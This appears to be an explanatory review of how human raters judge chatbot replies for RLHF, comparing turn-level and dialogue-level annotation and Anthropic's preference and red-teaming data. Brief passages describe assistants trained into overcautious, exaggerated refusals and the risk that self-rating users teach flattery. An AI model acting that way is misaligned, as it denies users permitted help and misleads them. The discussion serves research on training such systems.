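# Turn-level and dialogue-level units for human preference annotation

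## What a rater can be asked to judge

Human preference annotation is the collection of people's judgments about an AI system's output. Developers use these judgments to train the system or to find out which of two systems people prefer. With a chatbot, they must decide how much of a conversation each judgment covers. A rater can judge one reply, every reply as the conversation goes on, or the finished conversation. These options differ in cost and in how much a system can learn from them.

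### How judgments train an assistant

Most of this annotation is used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives a text a numerical score predicting how much people would like it. In the last step, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't judge these answers, so training will probably not penalize a fault that raters had no chance to see when they gave their preferences.

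RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and AI models supply much of the feedback that once had to come from people. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The usual raw material is a choice between two answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the practical reason: people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal answer from scratch. To turn choices into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

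P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

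The formula does not fix the size of A and B. In ordinary RLHF, they are two replies to the same preceding conversation. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, also fit the formula to whole conversations, with one score for each finished transcript.

### Three units

In a **single-reply rating**, the rater judges one reply to a fixed, already written context and does not chat with anyone. Many test sets use this format. In *MultiChallenge*, by Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), each of the 273 items is a conversation of up to ten turns (a turn is one message by one speaker) that ends with a request from the user, and the model under test writes only the next reply. The format is easy to repeat because every model gets the same text. But Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Evaluation of Conversations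 is an Open Problem* that it misses faults that take several turns to appear, such as a chatbot that keeps repeating itself.

A **turn-level rating** is a judgment of each assistant reply in a conversation. Often the rater is also the person chatting, and stops to mark each reply. A **dialogue-level rating** is one judgment of the whole conversation. The case for it assumes that a conversation's quality is more than the sum of its replies, which may be right. But overall impressions have their own distortions. Smith and colleagues cite psychological work in which people give extra weight to what came first and last.

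The unit also limits which questions make sense. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) lists qualities to judge at each level. The turn-level list includes grammar and relevance to the user's last message. The dialogue-level list includes variety, depth of discussion and recovery from errors, which takes at least two replies, one to make the error and another to recover from it. Consistency, informativeness and overall quality are on both lists, so two studies that report "consistency" may be measuring different things.

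The first two units are not clearly separate in training data. According to Lambert, raters normally give a preference only on the last reply of a conversation, although some projects collect one at every reply. Developers can then split a long conversation into many training examples, each made of one reply and everything before it, so a rater's work on a live chat in effect becomes a set of single-reply judgments.

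### Scores or comparisons, participants or readers

Two further choices often travel with the unit, and it is easy to mistake their effects for effects of the unit itself.

A rater can be asked to give a score or make a comparison. A Likert score is a rating on a short numbered scale, usually 1 to 5. A pairwise comparison is a choice of the better of two replies or two conversations. Either method can be used with any of the three units. Some projects record comparisons on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", so a numbered scale on the form doesn't show which method is in use. Projects can also convert scores into comparisons afterwards by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one.

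Smith and colleagues list several weaknesses of scores. People are less reliable at placing something on an absolute scale than at telling two things apart. The first chatbot a rater meets can affect the scores for the next one. The pool of raters also changes over time, and researchers often have to rate old systems again when they add a new one. Comparisons share that last problem, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from six with four systems to 45 with ten. Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality, since the winner of a pair may be the less bad of two wrong answers.

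The other choice is who rates. A participant rates a conversation they took part in, while a reader rates someone else's transcript. Readers are convenient because researchers can reuse old conversations and show the same ones to several people, but it is doubtful that readers perceive what the participant perceived. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared people's ratings of their own conversations with four chatbots, designed for emotional support or general chat, with paid readers' ratings of the same transcripts. For individual conversations, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. For each chatbot's average rating, the correlation was 0.97, though the rank correlation was lower, at 0.61.

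The gap between readers' and users' judgments may depend on the unit. In conversational search, *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) reports that readers' satisfaction labels were closer to the users' own for single turns than for whole sessions. An experiment that compares participants' turn scores with readers' choices between dialogues changes the rater, the unit and the type of judgment at once, so its result cannot be attributed to the unit alone.

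Inspired by the RLHF researcher John Schulman, Lambert asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should also choose between the answers. A participant who has just stated an opinion may favour the answer that agrees with it, and the assistant would then learn to flatter. Having different people do the two jobs would remove that temptation, but it makes live annotation impractical because the conversation has to continue in real time.

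### Why two replies need the same context

Suppose a rater sees a good answer to a dull question and a mediocre answer to a fascinating one, and prefers the second. The choice reveals little about the two assistants. A small extension of the formula makes the trouble visible. Let the score of a reply y in context c be the sum of two parts, b(c) for how rewarding the conversation already was and q(c, y) for what the reply adds. If A and B answer the same context, then

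r(c, A) − r(c, B) = q(c, A) − q(c, B)

and b(c) drops out. If they answer different contexts c₁ and c₂, the term b(c₁) − b(c₂) stays in the difference, and the label mixes the quality of the replies with the quality of the situations.

Two live conversations can open with the same message, but once the assistants reply differently, the user has different things to respond to, and by the fourth reply the assistants may be answering unrelated requests. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) leaves out turn-by-turn comparison because a controlled comparison needs identical histories, which real conversations between people and chatbots don't have.

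Researchers have two ways to compare systems whose conversations diverge. Smith and colleagues show the participant two candidate replies at every turn, one from each system, and continue the chat from whichever the participant picks, so the next two replies also share a context. However, this doesn't show how the chat would have continued from the rejected reply, and the resulting conversation can mix replies from both systems in a way that neither would have produced alone. Lang and colleagues instead compare finished conversations that share only their starting point. The rater is then also judging where each conversation went, which seems fair, since the assistants helped to steer it there. Some of the difference will still be due to chance in what the user said, and only more conversations can average that out.

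When assistants use tools, even an identical transcript may not be enough to compare two actions, because the text may not show parts of the state, such as the contents of a file or a web page. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) explains that measuring the effect of one action against another requires restoring the same state before each, then running both branches under the same rules and scoring.

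### How far raters agree

Any of these labels is only useful if it depends on the conversation more than on who happened to rate it. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same label. The usual statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when labels are assigned at random. A version for numbered scales treats ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Under a common guideline, even tentative conclusions require a score above 0.67.

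Agreement on ratings of conversations tends to fall far below that. The readers hired by Svikhnushina and Pu reached agreement of between 0.05 and 0.11. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and scored each on 18 qualities. Alpha ranged from 0.14 to 0.28.

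Much of the disagreement behind these low figures came from some raters in the film study being consistently stricter than others. When reliability required raters to give the same absolute score, a single rater's reliability was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Once Müller and colleagues allowed for each rater's strictness, a single rating of satisfaction had a reliability of 0.30, and they estimated that averaging about five ratings would raise this to 0.69. For how human the recommender seemed, the same averaging would raise reliability only from 0.12 to 0.41. Extra raters help only when the individual ratings contain some signal. Comparisons avoid the strictness problem because a strict rater and a generous one can still pick the same winner.

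High agreement has its own trap, since raters who all overlook the same mistake agree perfectly.

### The dinner example

A user planning a dinner says at the start that one guest cannot eat nuts. Assistant A asks about the budget, then gives a suitable menu after the user answers. Assistant B immediately gives an attractive, nut-free menu. It then answers two questions about wine and timing, but when the user asks for a dessert, it suggests an almond cake in its fourth reply.

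The table gives a plausible record under each unit. The scores are invented.

| What the rater judges | Likely record |
|---|---|
| Single reply, with the user's opening message as context | B's menu beats A's question |
| Single reply, with B's conversation up to the dessert request as context | The almond cake loses to any nut-free dessert |
| Every turn, with scores | A: 3, 5. B: 5, 4, 4, 1 |
| Every turn, with a choice that continues the chat | B's menu wins the first turn, and A's budget question never gets an answer |
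| Whole dialogue, with a comparison | A beats B |

The first two rows use the same unit but favour different behaviour. A single-reply rating can catch a mistake that depends on something said much earlier, provided the chosen context allows that mistake to occur. In a similar case from *MultiChallenge*, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes. For each item, a human annotator writes a yes-or-no question that can be answered from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Automatic judges built on the models of the time agreed with experienced human raters in 93% of cases when given these questions, and in 36% when given the raw conversation instead.

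The turn scores are just as sensitive to a single lapse by the rater. They average 4.0 for A and 3.5 for B, but if the rater has forgotten the guest by the fourth reply and gives the cake a 5, B's average rises to 4.5 and B wins.

The dialogue-level comparison gets the ranking right if the rater notices the almonds, but it does not record why. Working out which turns caused a good or bad overall result is called credit assignment. A training method that spreads the verdict evenly over the replies will discourage B's sensible first menu along with the cake. Zhang describes the same effect in AI agents on long tasks, where dozens of correct steps receive the same penalty as the one wrong step before them. Turn scores identify the cake as the mistake, but they also give a middling mark to A's question about the budget, because the rater had to score it before seeing the menu it led to.

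## How the rater's view of the conversation changes the labels

Suppose a rater sees only the part of the dinner conversation where the user requests a dessert and the assistant suggests an almond cake. The rater gives the suggestion a good mark because they haven't seen the earlier message about the nuts. Hiring more raters won't correct the label if they see only the same two messages, because they will give it a good mark too. Researchers have measured how much labels change when raters see more of a conversation, and how much outsiders' labels differ from those of the user who took part in it.

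### Hiding the earlier messages

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) took 40 conversations from a public collection in which one person recommends films to another, and asked crowd workers to judge selected replies by the recommender. Workers judged relevance by answering yes or no to whether the film met the user's request, and rated usefulness on a three-point scale. Three workers judged each reply on each quality.

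Workers saw the same replies in every condition, but the surrounding text changed. In C0, they saw only the user's latest message and the reply. In C3 they also saw three earlier messages, and in C7 they saw seven, which was most of a typical conversation of ten or eleven messages. Three other conditions replaced the earlier messages with the user's first request copied from the chat, a summary written by the language model GPT-4, or GPT-4's one-sentence statement of the user's need.

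The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, and pₑ is the share expected by chance.

| What workers saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier messages (C0) | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages (C3) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
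| Seven earlier messages (C7) | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A GPT-4 statement of the user's need | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Agreement on relevance rose each time raters were given more context, but agreement on usefulness rose slightly and then fell. Siro and colleagues attribute the fall to conflicting evidence. In some chats, the recommender suggested a film the user had already mentioned or seen, and the user then said they would watch it, so a worker who had read all the context had reasons to rate the reply as useful and reasons not to. With so few replies, the fall could also be due to chance. The relevance and usefulness results aren't directly comparable either, because only the usefulness raters saw the user's next message.

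Context also changed which answer the workers agreed on. They called more replies relevant when they saw no earlier messages than when they saw three or seven. If a user asks for something similar to a film named earlier, a worker who can't see the name has no reason to call any suggestion irrelevant. Unlike random noise, this bias doesn't shrink as a project adds raters.

The labels differed surprisingly often between C0 and C7. For relevance, they matched for about 61% of replies, compared with half by chance. For usefulness, they matched for about 15%, less than the one in three expected from picking randomly among three labels. A change of workers is unlikely to explain this, because workers within each condition mostly agreed with one another. The groups were in effect answering different questions. The users had left no ratings, so the experiment can't show which group came closest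 to their opinion.

The user's first request worked best as a substitute. It gave the highest agreement on both qualities, and its relevance labels matched those from C7 for about 70% of replies. Using it saves a lot of reading time, but how well it works depends on the material. Users in this collection usually stated one preference early and kept to it. The shortcut would also work in the dinner example, where the first message mentions the nuts, but it would fail if the user didn't mention them until the third message.

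GPT-4's texts did less well. The statement of need produced no more agreement than showing nothing, and the researchers had to regenerate 15 summaries that left out too many of the films. Workers also complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions. A current model would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but with any summary, the summarizer still decides what the rater needs to know.

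### Showing what the user said next

Raters can also be shown later turns. In a companion study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), the same researchers took 100 exchanges from the film collection, each consisting of a request and a reply. Some workers saw only the exchange, while others also saw the user's next message. Three workers per exchange scored each of four qualities from 0 to 100.

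When workers could see the next message, the median usefulness score fell from 70 to 56. Median relevance fell only from 71 to 65, and the difference in mean relevance was not statistically significant. Without the next message, workers scored usefulness much as they scored relevance, apparently because they had little else to judge it by.

A later message can change how a rater judges an earlier reply. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a light but thought-provoking film and names two films as models, including *Inception*. The recommender suggests *The Matrix*, which seems reasonable, but the user then objects that they wanted films by Christopher Nolan, the director of *Inception*. The request had several possible readings, and only the user knew which one mattered. In other chats, the user says in the next message that they have already seen the film, so a relevant suggestion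 turns out to be useless to them.

With the extra information, the correlation between the usefulness scores and two experts' ratings of the user's satisfaction rose from 0.55 to 0.66. For relevance it fell from 0.56 to 0.51. Some workers were partly rating the user's reaction, giving high relevance scores to suggestions that ignored the request because the user had accepted them, and low scores to suggestions that fitted the request but didn't appeal to the user.

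Siro and colleagues also conclude that seeing the next message helps workers agree when a request is unclear. The evidence for this is weak. When workers saw the message, overall kappa fell for three of the four qualities, and for relevance it fell from 0.70 to 0.57. The claimed improvement is among the roughly 50 exchanges per quality on which workers had disagreed most without the message. Between 18 and 25 of these, depending on the quality, moved into the low-disagreement half once the message was visible. But if the amount of disagreement on each exchange were pure chance, about half would have moved anyway.

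Whether to show raters the user's next message depends on what the label is for. Raters who don't see it judge whether the reply was sensible given what the assistant knew, while raters who do see it come closer to judging whether the reply worked for this user. In preference data, the user answers at most one of the two candidate replies, so at least one has no next message to show.

### When readers and participants disagree

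Someone who reads a whole conversation may still judge it differently from the person who had it. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022), in *What is wrong with you?*, collected ratings of both written and spoken chats. The written part, released as the ConTurE dataset, covers about 1,000 replies from 119 existing chatbot conversations. Three crowd workers rated each reply as disliked, somewhat liked or liked. Agreement between them was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, far below the usual threshold of 0.67. The majority's choice became the final label, and a researcher's score broke ties.

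The comparison between readers and participants comes from the spoken chats, in which members of the public talked to a chatbot through Amazon's Alexa and could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. For 687 of these conversations, an experienced annotator read the full transcript, marked each reply as appropriate or not, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The average of the annotator's turn labels correlated at 0.50 with the annotator's overall rating, but only at 0.16 with the user's. The turn labels therefore accounted for 25% of the variation in the annotator's overall ratings and less than 3% of the variation in users' ratings (the squared correlations).

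Ghazarian and colleagues suggest several reasons. Ratings on numbered scales are generally noisy. Annotators could reread the transcript, whereas people in a spoken chat may forget what was said earlier. Annotators who only read the words may also miss the tone of voice.

A simpler alternative explanation is that the same annotator marked the replies and gave the overall rating. If that annotator was strict, or disliked long anecdotes, both sets of labels would reflect it and the correlation between them would rise. The user's rating came from another person with other habits. So comparing 0.50 with 0.16 doesn't separate the effect of reading a conversation rather than taking part in it from the effect of having one person give both sets of labels.

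Another result in the same paper helps test the explanation about tone. The researchers used a program to estimate, from the words and the sound of the voice, how positive each user message was. Average positivity correlated at 0.38 with the users' ratings, so the conversations contained information about those ratings that the turn labels had missed. But it correlated at 0.48 with the overall ratings of annotators who had only the transcript. Much of the users' mood must therefore have been visible in the text, so missed tone can't be the full explanation.

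The evidence on forgetting is just as inconclusive. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that later turns had more effect on dialogue scores. Forgetting would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. In a better test, one annotator would mark the replies and a second would rate the conversation, with some annotators listening to the recording. For now, it is safe to conclude only that averaged turn labels from readers were a poor guide to these users' overall opinions, for reasons that remain uncertain.

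### What an outside reader may miss

Some of the information a rater needs may lie outside the conversation. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used scores from the users themselves. Its 115 participants planned meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with an AI assistant, following their own preferences. After each conversation they scored every reply from 1 to 5, which produced 8,060 scored replies.

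The researchers then tested how well an outsider could predict these scores. They used AI models as the outsiders, mostly the small open model Qwen3-8B, so the results are only indirect evidence about human readers. Models given no information about the user reached a correlation of at most 0.21 with the user's scores. A model also given the user's profile and a summary of how the same user had scored replies in other kinds of task reached 0.36.

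Most of the judge's gain may come from knowing how generously each user scores, rather than what each user likes. A cruder method achieved a correlation of 0.33 without assessing the new reply at all. It found a similar reply that the same user had scored in another task and reused that score. If scoring habits do explain most of the gain, an outsider could judge a reply well and still fail to predict the user's score.

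Users' personal requirements seem to matter for finding the replies they disliked. The better-informed judge had an F1 score of 0.37, compared with 0.24 for the cruder method. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method catches more of these replies with fewer false alarms. A short recommendation may please a user who wants a direct answer and disappoint one who expected detailed steps, and the transcript may not show which the user wanted.

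These correlations probably understate how well a careful human reader could do. The better-informed judge saw only the last five messages before each exchange, and about 84% of the replies received a 4 or 5, which left little variation to predict. Participants also scored the replies after the conversation had ended, when they knew how each suggestion had turned out, so their turn scores may reflect some of the same kind of hindsight that the film raters got from seeing the next message.

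Studies with human readers support the same conclusion, especially for judgments about feelings. *Substance over Style* (2025) compared users' ratings of AI coaching conversations with the averaged ratings of three experts and found low to moderate agreement on 19 questions. Agreement was lowest on questions about motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), readers labelled the emotions in other people's posts, and kappa between readers and writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Although posts differ from chats, readers of both have to infer feelings that the writer already knows.

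More detailed ratings don't necessarily supply the missing information. In the study by Müller and colleagues, readers of film conversations scored 18 qualities, but many of those scores reflected a single impression of how good the conversation was, which psychologists call a halo effect.

Comparisons don't solve the problem either, although they remove differences in strictness. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two readers looked at each of 175 pairs of dialogues and guessed which one the user would find more satisfying, or called them about the same. They gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. With ties left out, agreement rose to 65.1%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

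### Agreement on turns and on whole dialogues

Either unit could give higher agreement. Raters have less to weigh up in a single reply, while a whole conversation gives them more evidence, but they can disagree about which parts matter. Two projects measured agreement at both levels on the same material.

In *ComperDial*, Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues (2024) had six trained staff members score replies from 97 chatbots and two people. On the same scale from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.56 for 10,395 single replies and 0.62 for 1,485 dialogues. Agreement was slightly higher for dialogues, but the dialogue raters had extra instructions to look for habits that appear only across several replies, such as constant long-windedness or always sympathizing with the other speaker before offering a thought. Clearer instructions alone could have raised agreement.

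The dialogues were also unusual because the chatbot never had to continue from its own words. Each dialogue started as a conversation between two people. A chatbot wrote a reply at seven points, but the original human reply replaced each one in the history. The dialogue-level score was in effect a joint score for seven single replies. A misunderstanding in one reply couldn't affect later ones, and the chatbot had no chance to recover from it.

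This helps explain why the average of the turn scores correlated at 0.86 with the dialogue score, compared with 0.50 for the spoken Alexa chats. But the two levels sometimes ranked chatbots differently. In one example, set at the opening of a fruit market, one chatbot's turn scores averaged 3.76 and another's 2.86, but the first scored 3.00 for the whole dialogue and the second 3.67. Wakaki and colleagues found that some of the dialogues that scored lower as a whole than turn by turn had replies that were informative but always lengthy. A rater may see one long reply as thorough but find the chatbot tiring by the seventh.

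The other project used live conversations. For *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, Joko (2026) built CRSArena-Eval, a dataset of ratings for 467 chats between users and nine recommendation chatbots, with 2,235 replies in total. At least three crowd workers, who read the chats but had not taken part in them, answered two questions about every reply and then five about the whole conversation. Joko also reports alphas for the same qualities on AB-ReDial, an older set of ratings of film conversations between people.

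| Question | Unit | CRSArena-Eval | AB-ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply make sense and meet the user's interests? | Turn | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Does the reply make the user want to continue? | Turn | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Does the assistant understand the request? | Dialogue | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Does the user finally accept a suggestion? | Dialogue | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Does a suitable suggestion come within three interactions? | Dialogue | 0.29 | 0.23 |
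| Does the assistant try to interest the user in something new? | Dialogue | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| What is the overall impression? | Dialogue | 0.57 | 0.32 |

In CRSArena-Eval, agreement between workers depended more on the question than on whether they rated a turn or a whole dialogue. Workers agreed about as much on the relevance of a reply as on the overall impression, and much less on some other questions at both levels. Questions that seemed factual were not always easier. To judge whether a suitable suggestion came early, for example, workers first had to decide what would suit the user. The form also made workers judge every reply before giving their overall impression, so the overall impressions were not independent of the turn labels.

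### Why alphas from different studies cannot be ranked

Alpha was 0.31 for ConTurE and 0.62 for ComperDial's dialogues. Such figures can't be used to rank rating methods, because alpha depends on the disagreement expected by chance, which changes with how varied the conversations are.

Suppose two raters mark replies as good or bad and disagree on 10% of them. If half of all labels are "good", two labels drawn at random will differ 50% of the time, and

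α = 1 − 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.80

If 90% of the labels are "good", random labels will differ only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and

α = 1 − 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

The raters disagree the same number of times in both cases, and only the mix of good and bad replies differs. Raters can therefore look less reliable when an assistant improves until nearly all its replies are acceptable.

The difference between the two columns of Joko's table may partly reflect this. Agreement on the same question, about the overall impression, was 0.57 in CRSArena-Eval and 0.32 in the older dataset. Joko takes the higher figures as a sign of better annotation. That may be right, since workers on CRSArena-Eval had to pass a quiz on the definitions, and the project excluded those who too often disagreed with experts on hidden test items. But its nine chatbots also differed widely in quality, while the older conversations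 were between people, who probably gave the raters fewer obvious failures to agree on.

Other differences between the studies have the same effect. ComperDial used trained staff and replies that ranged from incoherent to human, while ConTurE used crowd workers, a three-point scale and a question about liking. The version of the statistic also matters, since one that allows for near misses will usually give a higher figure. To find out whether turns or dialogues are easier to agree on, researchers would have to ask comparable raters the same question about the same conversations at both levels, and publish the raw disagreement and the spread of scores alongside alpha.

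## Choosing between two replies at every turn: Anthropic's assistant data and its limits

In 2022 the AI developer Anthropic released one of the first public preference datasets for general-purpose assistants. Participants produced the labels by choosing between two replies at every turn of a live chat. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data and trained an assistant on it. Many later datasets also compare two replies to the same context, so the strengths and weaknesses of this design apply to more than Anthropic's data.

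### About four comparisons from one conversation

A crowd worker writes a message asking for help with any task that involves only text. The screen shows two replies, which may come from the same model or from two different ones. The worker presses one of a row of buttons to choose the more helpful and honest reply and record how strong the preference is. Only the chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, and the worker then writes the next message. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons. Facebook's researchers used a similar interface in the same year to compare chatbots.

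Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed the weakest preference the buttons allowed, and treated the rest as equally strong. They instructed workers to press a button near the middle if the replies were equally good, and especially if both had serious problems, so that the assistant would not learn from the less bad of two bad answers. But the chat still had to continue from one of the two replies, so a bad reply could remain in the context of every later comparison in that chat even if it produced no label.

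The two replies always share a context, which makes the comparison fair, and the format also saves reading. A worker who makes four comparisons in one chat writes four user messages. If four other people each made one of those comparisons from a transcript, they would read ten user messages in total (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), plus the earlier replies. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness in this way, and another 44,000 from red-teaming, in which workers try to provoke harmful replies so that developers can train the assistant not to give them.

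Four labels from one chat provide less information than four from separate chats, because they share a topic, a worker and any misunderstanding between the worker and the assistant. The data also relied heavily on a few workers; at one point, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of it.

The labels were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on about 63% of roughly 320 sampled comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was harder than average. Part of the disagreement may also be because the researchers were reading other people's chats, and readers usually judge chats differently from participants.

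There is some evidence that long contexts did not make the labels much worse. The reward model predicted workers' choices slightly better at the first turn than at later turns, where its accuracy was nearly constant.

Anthropic also tried having workers review one another's conversations, checking each comparison and rating the overall quality. Agreement between participant and reviewer was a poor guide to conversation quality. Workers found it harder to choose between replies in more sophisticated conversations, so those who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. Anthropic relied on spot checks of the workers' writing instead.

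### How each choice shapes the next context

Let c₁ be the worker's opening message, y₁ the reply the worker chooses and u₂ the worker's next message. The contexts then grow like this:

c₂ = (c₁, y₁, u₂)

c₃ = (c₂, y₂, u₃)

Each choice labels a pair of replies and also sets the context for the next turn. Workers continued the helpfulness chats from the better reply, so those conversations tended to improve. The red-teaming chats tended to get worse because workers picked the more harmful reply and continued from it.

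To see how large this effect could be, suppose that each reply independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake and that workers notice every mistake.

| How the chat continues | Mistake enters the context at a given turn | At least one mistake in the context by the fourth reply |
|---|---|---|
| From the only reply, as in ordinary use | 10% | 27% |
| From the better of two replies | 1% | 3% |
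| From the worse of two replies | 19% | 47% |

Real workers miss mistakes, and one mistake often leads to another, so the true differences are probably smaller, but they should be in the same direction. Helpfulness data collected this way will have relatively few conversations in which the assistant has to recover from its own error. In the dinner example, a worker who rejects the almond cake never sees how the assistant would have responded to a complaint about it.

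Bai and colleagues were more worried about the red-teaming data. Earlier in the project, many of their trained assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score. A better response might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it, but the assistant could learn little about doing this from the data beyond the first turn, because workers had steered those conversations towards the more harmful of the two replies.

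Picking the more harmful of two replies gives as much information about that pair as picking the less harmful one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a worker finds A more harmful than B is one minus the probability that the worker finds B more harmful than A. If asking for the more harmful reply did damage, it must have done so mainly through the later contexts and the replies that models wrote in them.

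This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic didn't collect the same data both ways to test it. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. That could have worked by making refusals less rewarding overall, even if the direction of the conversations didn't cause the problem.

Anthropic's researchers recommend that other developers have workers continue from the better reply, even in red-teaming. But in early trials, workers who had to provoke harmful behaviour and also pick the least harmful reply sometimes got confused and made errors. An interface could instead record the worker's preference without letting it determine how the conversation continues, for example by continuing from one of the two replies at random.

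Another experiment in the paper offers some evidence that the source of the conversations matters. Bai and colleagues trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from their original model and another on the same number, drawn equally from the original model, an improved version and models they updated roughly every week. Workers preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. The improved models changed the candidate replies as well as the contexts, though, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of context.

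An early choice has even more influence in some projects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes PRISM, an earlier dataset in which participants first chose among replies from different models. The model they preferred then wrote all the candidate replies for the rest of the conversation.

### The overall rating in the red-teaming data

The red-teaming data described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) was collected with an early hybrid of turn-level and dialogue-level annotation. At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies. At the end, the worker rated from 0 to 4 how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad. A conversation could thus produce several turn-level comparisons and one dialogue-level Likert score, all from the worker who took part in it.

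The researchers trained the reward model on the comparisons from conversations with one version of the assistant, which is why that version accounts for 17,739 of the 38,961 conversations in the dataset. They averaged the final overall ratings for each type and size of model to measure the systems, and did not train the reward model on them. Some later hybrids, such as *InterMT* (2025), also train reward models on preferences about the whole conversation.

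Ganguli and colleagues also used the reward model to measure systems. They ran it on every assistant reply, with everything before it as context, and took the lowest score as the score for the conversation. Using the average instead made little difference to their results. These scores generally fell as the workers' success ratings rose, but the match was imperfect. Judged by the lowest score, assistants trained with RLHF became harder to attack as the models got larger, while the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

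The workers' ratings seem the safer evidence, because RLHF had trained those assistants to get high scores from this type of reward model, so a good score partly reflects that training. But the workers' ratings have problems too. Three readers also rated each conversation in a subset of 1,000. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.32 for the participant and the three readers together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the participant. Readers apparently agreed with one another somewhat more than they agreed with the participant.

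The interface also affects what the final rating means. Ganguli and colleagues point out that showing two replies gives the worker twice as many chances per turn to catch harmful behaviour. The worker then continues from the worse reply, so the rated conversation is probably worse than the same worker would have had with an assistant that gave one reply at a time. A final rating of a helpfulness chat would have the opposite bias.

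### What a shared context leaves out

In Anthropic's data, the two texts in a pair are identical up to the last reply. A reward model can still learn from these pairs that a reply should respect earlier requirements, as when a worker rejects the almond cake. But the data has no labels comparing two courses a conversation could have taken.

A chat with two possible replies at each of four turns can follow 2⁴ = 16 paths, even if the user writes only one message in response to each reply. The worker follows one of these paths and makes all four comparisons along it.

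Anthropic tried to make up for this by telling workers to give credit to a reply that drew out information the assistant could use later in the conversation. A worker could therefore prefer the question about the dinner budget to an immediate menu. However, the worker had to guess how useful the question would be, and the data has no label to correct a wrong guess.

When two replies share a context, the part of the score that depends only on that context, b(c), cancels out of the comparison. A reward model could therefore give b(c) any value and still predict every choice in the data equally well. This is harmless for ordinary RLHF. Bai and colleagues had the assistant write one reply to each context and scored it at the end, so b(c) would be the same for every possible reply.

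Scores for conversations with different histories are hard to compare because their difference includes b(c₁) − b(c₂), which the labels don't determine. The model still scores each conversation, but the comparison depends partly on how the network happens to generalize. Ganguli and colleagues took this risk when they picked the lowest-scoring reply in a conversation, since each reply has a different context. The relationship between their scores and the workers' ratings suggests that the network generalized well enough to be useful, though the labels couldn't guarantee that it would.

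### The unit in recent datasets

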